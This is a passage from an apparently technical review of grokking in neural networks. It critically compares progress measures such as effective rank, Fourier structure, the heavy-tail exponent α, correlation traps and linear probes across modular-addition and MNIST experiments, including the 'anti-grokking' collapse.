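No limit clearly made networks grok earlier. Some conditions had a lower average grokking time than the control, but in each of them some networks failed to grok within 25,000 steps, so the average leaves out the slowest networks.

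The evidence that low rank prevents grokking is weaker. Four of five networks grokked with an embedding of rank 24, but only one of five did with rank 32. There is no obvious reason why a looser limit would do more harm, so with five networks per condition, chance probably plays a large part. The embedding control took 18,050 steps on average to grok, so even a moderate delay would push grokking past the end of training in many runs.

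A second network, with two layers and 128 neurons that square their inputs, shows why the control matters. It normally grokked at about step 12,800. With a factorised first layer, it grokked at step 2,000 at full rank and at step 4,500 with the rank limited to 32. Limiting the rank more than doubled the delay relative to the full-rank control, but seems to make grokking almost three times as fast if the comparison is with the ordinary network.

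Mehendale and Chopra also tried a nuclear-norm penalty, which needs no factorisation. By step 11,500 the penalty had lowered the first layer's effective rank to 79, compared with 116 without it, but grokking came later, at step 16,200 instead of 12,700.

They conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause. The results are evidence that low rank isn't enough to produce grokking, but they leave other causal roles for compression open. A limit on rank doesn't help the network find the right directions. The control was also under pressure towards low rank, because weight decay on A and B acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of W. Notsawo and colleagues' networks grokked with a nuclear-norm penalty in place of weight decay, so pressure towards low rank can apparently replace weight decay, even though imposing low rank in addition to weight decay doesn't help. Keeping a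 transformer's rank high to see whether it can still grok would test whether compression is necessary.

### Effective rank without a link to accuracy

In the two-layer network, effective rank barely moved while test accuracy rose. It fell by about 10% much later in training, and the size of that fall depended on settings that hardly affected generalisation:

| Weight decay | Mean grokking step | Later fall in effective rank |
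|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,700 | 14.9% |
| 0.01 | 12,700 | 9.7% |
| 0.1 | 13,400 | 0.5% |

Even a technical constant of the optimiser could change the effective rank. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small number ε, which prevents division by zero. Mehendale and Chopra took three networks at step 20,000, when they already answered every test pair correctly, and continued training with different values of ε. The average effective rank ended between 95 and 118, depending on ε, while test accuracy stayed at 100%. Effective rank fell because the strongest directions grew while the weaker half stayed roughly the same size. Here effective rank reflects what the optimiser does to the weights after generalisation is complete.

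Another common way to measure compression is to delete a matrix's weakest directions until test accuracy drops, then count how many are left. This count can mislead for a different reason. In the two-layer network, it fell from 110 to 65 between steps 12,500 and 20,000, but the number of directions needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. Over the same period, the median gap between the right answer's score and the next highest grew more than fourfold, so the network could lose more directions before any answer changed, even though its function had not become simpler. In the transformers, the count based on outputs did fall as test accuracy rose, from 27–53 directions per matrix to 8–13 after grokking.

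### Fourier structure without generalisation

The inverse participation ratio, which measures how strongly a neuron's weights concentrate on a single wave, also fails to separate networks that grok from networks that don't. Mehendale and Chopra computed it from the embeddings of their transformers and set an alarm at three standard deviations above its average over the first 2,500 steps. The alarm went off before the grokking step in all 14 grokking networks they examined. But it also went off in all seven transformers that never grokked, and a similar alarm went off in all five two-layer networks trained on random labels, which have no rule to learn.

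Some of the seven transformers might have grokked with more training, which would make their alarms early rather than false. That explanation doesn't apply to the networks with random labels, so a rise in wave structure doesn't show that a network is about to generalise. Excluded loss has done better on this test, though on much less evidence. It did not rise in the one control network that Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay.

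### Anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, found a more demanding test. They trained a three-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for ten million steps, with initial weights eight times their normal size and no weight decay. Test accuracy began its late rise after about 100,000 steps, peaked after about a million, and then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse anti-grokking.

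In the extended 2026 version of their paper, Prakash and Martin added a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97% in the grokking phase and 68% after the collapse. They exaggerate when they describe both cases as a return to chance, which is 10% for ten digits and below 1% for 113 answers.

A measure that tracks generalisation should respond when generalisation disappears. On MNIST, four existing measures did not do so in a way that would identify the collapse:

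- **Weight norm:** It rose continually, through both the improvement and the collapse.
- **Activation sparsity:** It had a small dip near peak accuracy and then kept rising. A similar dip appeared in a run with weight decay, where test accuracy fell only slightly.
- **Absolute weight entropy:** It fell sharply during the collapse, as it can when large weights grow, although Golechha had linked a sharp fall to generalisation.
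- **Approximate local circuit complexity:** It stayed low, which Golechha had also linked to generalisation.

### The heavy-tail exponent

Prakash and Martin proposed their own measure, the exponent α, as the one that separates all three phases. For a weight matrix W, they take the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, divided by a constant, and assume that their density falls in proportion to λ^(−α) above a starting point, which the software chooses to give the best fit. In a long tail, the number of eigenvalues larger than x falls as x^(−(α − 1)), so doubling x leaves half as many if α = 2 and an eighth as many if α = 4. A low α means that a few directions are far stronger than the rest.

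Their theory treats 2 as ideal, lower values as a sign of overfitting, and values above about 5 or 6 as nearly random. Both versions also use a second signal, correlation traps, which is the primary one in the 2026 version. To find these traps, Prakash and Martin shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern among them, and look for eigenvalues well above the largest that a random matrix should have.

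| | Before grokking | Near peak accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, average α | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, traps in layers 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 7.5 and 1 |
| Modular addition, average α | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |
| Modular addition, traps per matrix | 0 | 0 | 4.88 |

On MNIST, α separates the three phases, including when the initial weights were only four times their normal size. In the run with weight decay, it stayed near 2 while test accuracy stayed high. But the average at peak accuracy was 2.9, some way from the supposed ideal. The first layer's average of 0.9 after the collapse is also hard to interpret, because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less requires the tail to stop at some largest value, so the figure depends on where the fit ends.

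On modular addition, the exponent α returned almost to its pre-grokking value after the collapse, so it can't distinguish a network that has lost the rule from one that hasn't learned it yet. The threshold of 2 also fails. An α below 2 is supposed to indicate overfitting, but four of the eight weight matrices were below 2 near peak accuracy, and all eight were above 3 in the collapsed network. Prakash and Martin argue that this network overfits in every phase and that this distorts the fit, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

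The claim that α gives early warning has also weakened. The 2025 version reports that α fell below 2 before and during the loss of accuracy on MNIST, but the 2026 version places the drop just after it. Neither version gives a lead time.

Correlation traps are the better signal, since they appeared on both tasks only after the peak, but they are less specific than their name implies. Shuffling preserves the size of every weight, so a single very large weight can produce a trap. Prakash and Martin prove that one such weight is enough, and in their 200 × 784 first layer it would have to be about 42 times the standard deviation of the weights. A small shift in the average weight would have a similar effect. Checking directly for unusually large weights might therefore give much the same warning.

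The run with weight decay also developed traps late in training, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its test accuracy had fallen only slightly. Treating any trap as a warning would therefore have flagged this run. One table in the 2025 version even lists one trap per layer at peak accuracy, though another table lists none for the first layer.

Neither version includes an intervention on α or on the traps. One could shrink the outlying weights of a collapsed network and see whether its test accuracy recovers. The optimiser also needs checking, because Mehendale and Chopra found that ε affects how weights grow late in training, and the MNIST runs used the same optimiser and ε for a hundred times as many steps.

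### A collapse with the circuit still in place

The collapsed transformer also shows a limit of the Fourier measures. Prakash and Martin found the same three main frequencies (6, 16 and 49) before grokking, at peak accuracy and after the collapse. They averaged the logits of all candidate answers at the same distance from the right answer, which isolates the part of the output that follows the rule. The strongest wave in this average was about seven times larger after the collapse than at peak accuracy, yet the collapsed network answered only 60% of test pairs correctly.

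This resembles the earlier example with p = 7, in which a strong circuit gave wrong answers because other scores outweighed it. Restricted loss discards those other scores, so it would probably have stayed low during the collapse, although Prakash and Martin did not compute it. Restricted loss tracks how good the circuit is, and a network with a good circuit can still generalise badly.

A Fourier measure of the embedding would have given a different result. The three frequencies made up 28% of the embedding's squared size before grokking, 89% at peak accuracy and 12% after the collapse, so the Gini coefficient would have fallen while the circuit's output grew.

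### Representation and readout

*Two Speeds of Learning* examines which part of a network causes delayed generalisation. It divides the network into a representation φ(x), which is the values in the last hidden layer, and a readout W, which is the final matrix that maps φ(x) to the logits Wφ(x). A network can fail on unseen inputs because its representation doesn't separate the answers, or because its readout makes poor use of a representation that does.

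Critical dimension measures the quality of the representation, and lower values are better. The researchers group the examples by correct answer and project them onto randomly chosen directions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of directions at which a flat boundary can still separate two groups at least half the time.

A flat boundary can separate classes equally well in two representations whose critical dimensions differ. Suppose two groups have centres at −2 and 2 on a horizontal axis and a horizontal standard deviation of 1. Projecting the points onto this axis, the best direction, classifies 97.7% of them correctly however far the groups spread vertically. Projecting them onto a line at 60° to the axis gives 97% accuracy if the vertical standard deviation is 0.2, but only 59% if it is 5. The groups with less vertical spread have the lower critical dimension because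 most directions reveal the difference between them.

A linear probe tests the readout. At each checkpoint, the researchers freeze the representation, train a new readout with strong weight decay on the same training examples, and compare its test accuracy with the network's. If the probe does much better, the representation contains information that the network's readout could use but doesn't.

Across modular addition, permutation composition and sparse parities, critical dimension fell gradually in both fully connected networks and transformers. Roughly 20% to 80% of the fall on training examples, and 5% to 50% on test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise. This counts against the strict version of an influential account in which hidden layers learn almost nothing until grokking begins. But these shares include the period before the networks had fitted their training data, so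 some of the fall came before the plateau, and a share of 5% is very little early progress.

The researchers also compared how well the similarities between representations matched the labels, which indicates how quickly a new readout could learn from those representations. Before grokking, the match was much better on training examples than on test examples, and the difference shrank as the networks generalised. The difference was smaller in control runs that generalised without a long delay. Those runs also differed in settings such as the amount of data or the scale of the output weights, so they can't show that the representation alone determined the delay.

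### The MNIST example

The same analysis casts doubt on a well-known example of grokking outside arithmetic, the MNIST network from *Omnigrok*. *Two Speeds of Learning* reproduces it with 1,000 images and initial weights six times their normal size. Before test accuracy began its late rise, the probe's accuracy fell and critical dimension increased, so the representation was getting worse. During the plateau, the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for the network than for the probe, which means the readout was overfitting. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that the delayed generalisation is an artefact of the readout.

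Part of their argument is weak. They note that the network ended at about 80% test accuracy, while a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier, reaches almost 98%, but that higher figure is typical of training on all 60,000 images, not 1,000. They also report that the delay disappeared with normal initial weights and 10,000 images. But grokking on modular addition also disappears with more data, so its disappearance here doesn't by itself show that the delay was an artefact. The decline in the representation is better evidence of an artefact, because on the algebraic tasks the representation improved during the delay.

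Test accuracy on MNIST does rise late, so the example still meets the usual definition of grokking. But it doesn't show that a measure which changes at that point has detected new general features, because the measure may instead reflect a recovery from oversized initial weights.

This objection affects several measures. Golechha tested three measures mainly on a very similar network, and the MNIST evidence for α comes from nearly the same recipe. One of Humayun and colleagues' two examples of ordinary delayed generalisation also used an MNIST network with oversized initial weights. The objection applies less to their results on delayed robustness, which mostly come from other set-ups. None of these recipes exactly matches the one in *Two Speeds of Learning*, so each needs its own probe. A probe could also show whether the late collapse on MNIST damages the representation or only the readout.

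### Causal evidence by family

| Measure | Intervention | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted and excluded loss | Delete or isolate the key frequencies in finished networks | Performance depends on them | Does not test what sets the grokking step |
| Local complexity | Set the largest activations to zero in trained networks | Local complexity rises and robustness falls | Ordinary accuracy falls too |
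| Synergy | Train the most synergistic neurons alone | They grok | The neurons left out did not do much worse |
| Effective rank | Limit or penalise rank during training | Grokking comes no earlier | Rank was not kept high in the transformer |
| Spectral entropy of activity | Mix the representations of different inputs | Entropy stays higher and grokking comes later | Mixing may slow learning in other ways |
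| Weight norm | Hold the norm at a chosen value | The median grokking step ranges from 1,492 to 27,925 | Networks grok at every value tested |
| Critical dimension and probe gap | None | – | Control runs differ in several settings |
| α and correlation traps | None | – | Both can give the wrong answer |

The Fourier circuit has the best evidence of a direct role in producing correct answers on unseen inputs. But that evidence comes from interventions made after training, so it doesn't show that a stronger circuit would have made grokking happen earlier. The weight norm has the best evidence of an effect on timing, but it is a poor progress measure because networks also grok at a constant norm. Pulses of weight decay also change the timing, but they don't isolate the effect of any one quantity in the table.

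The interventions used to test synergy and local complexity don't yet separate the measured quantity from other effects. Effective rank has had the fairest test because of the full-rank control, and the result was negative. A comparable test of the Fourier circuit would strengthen or weaken the key frequencies during the plateau, hold the weight norm constant, and measure how much earlier or later grokking occurs.
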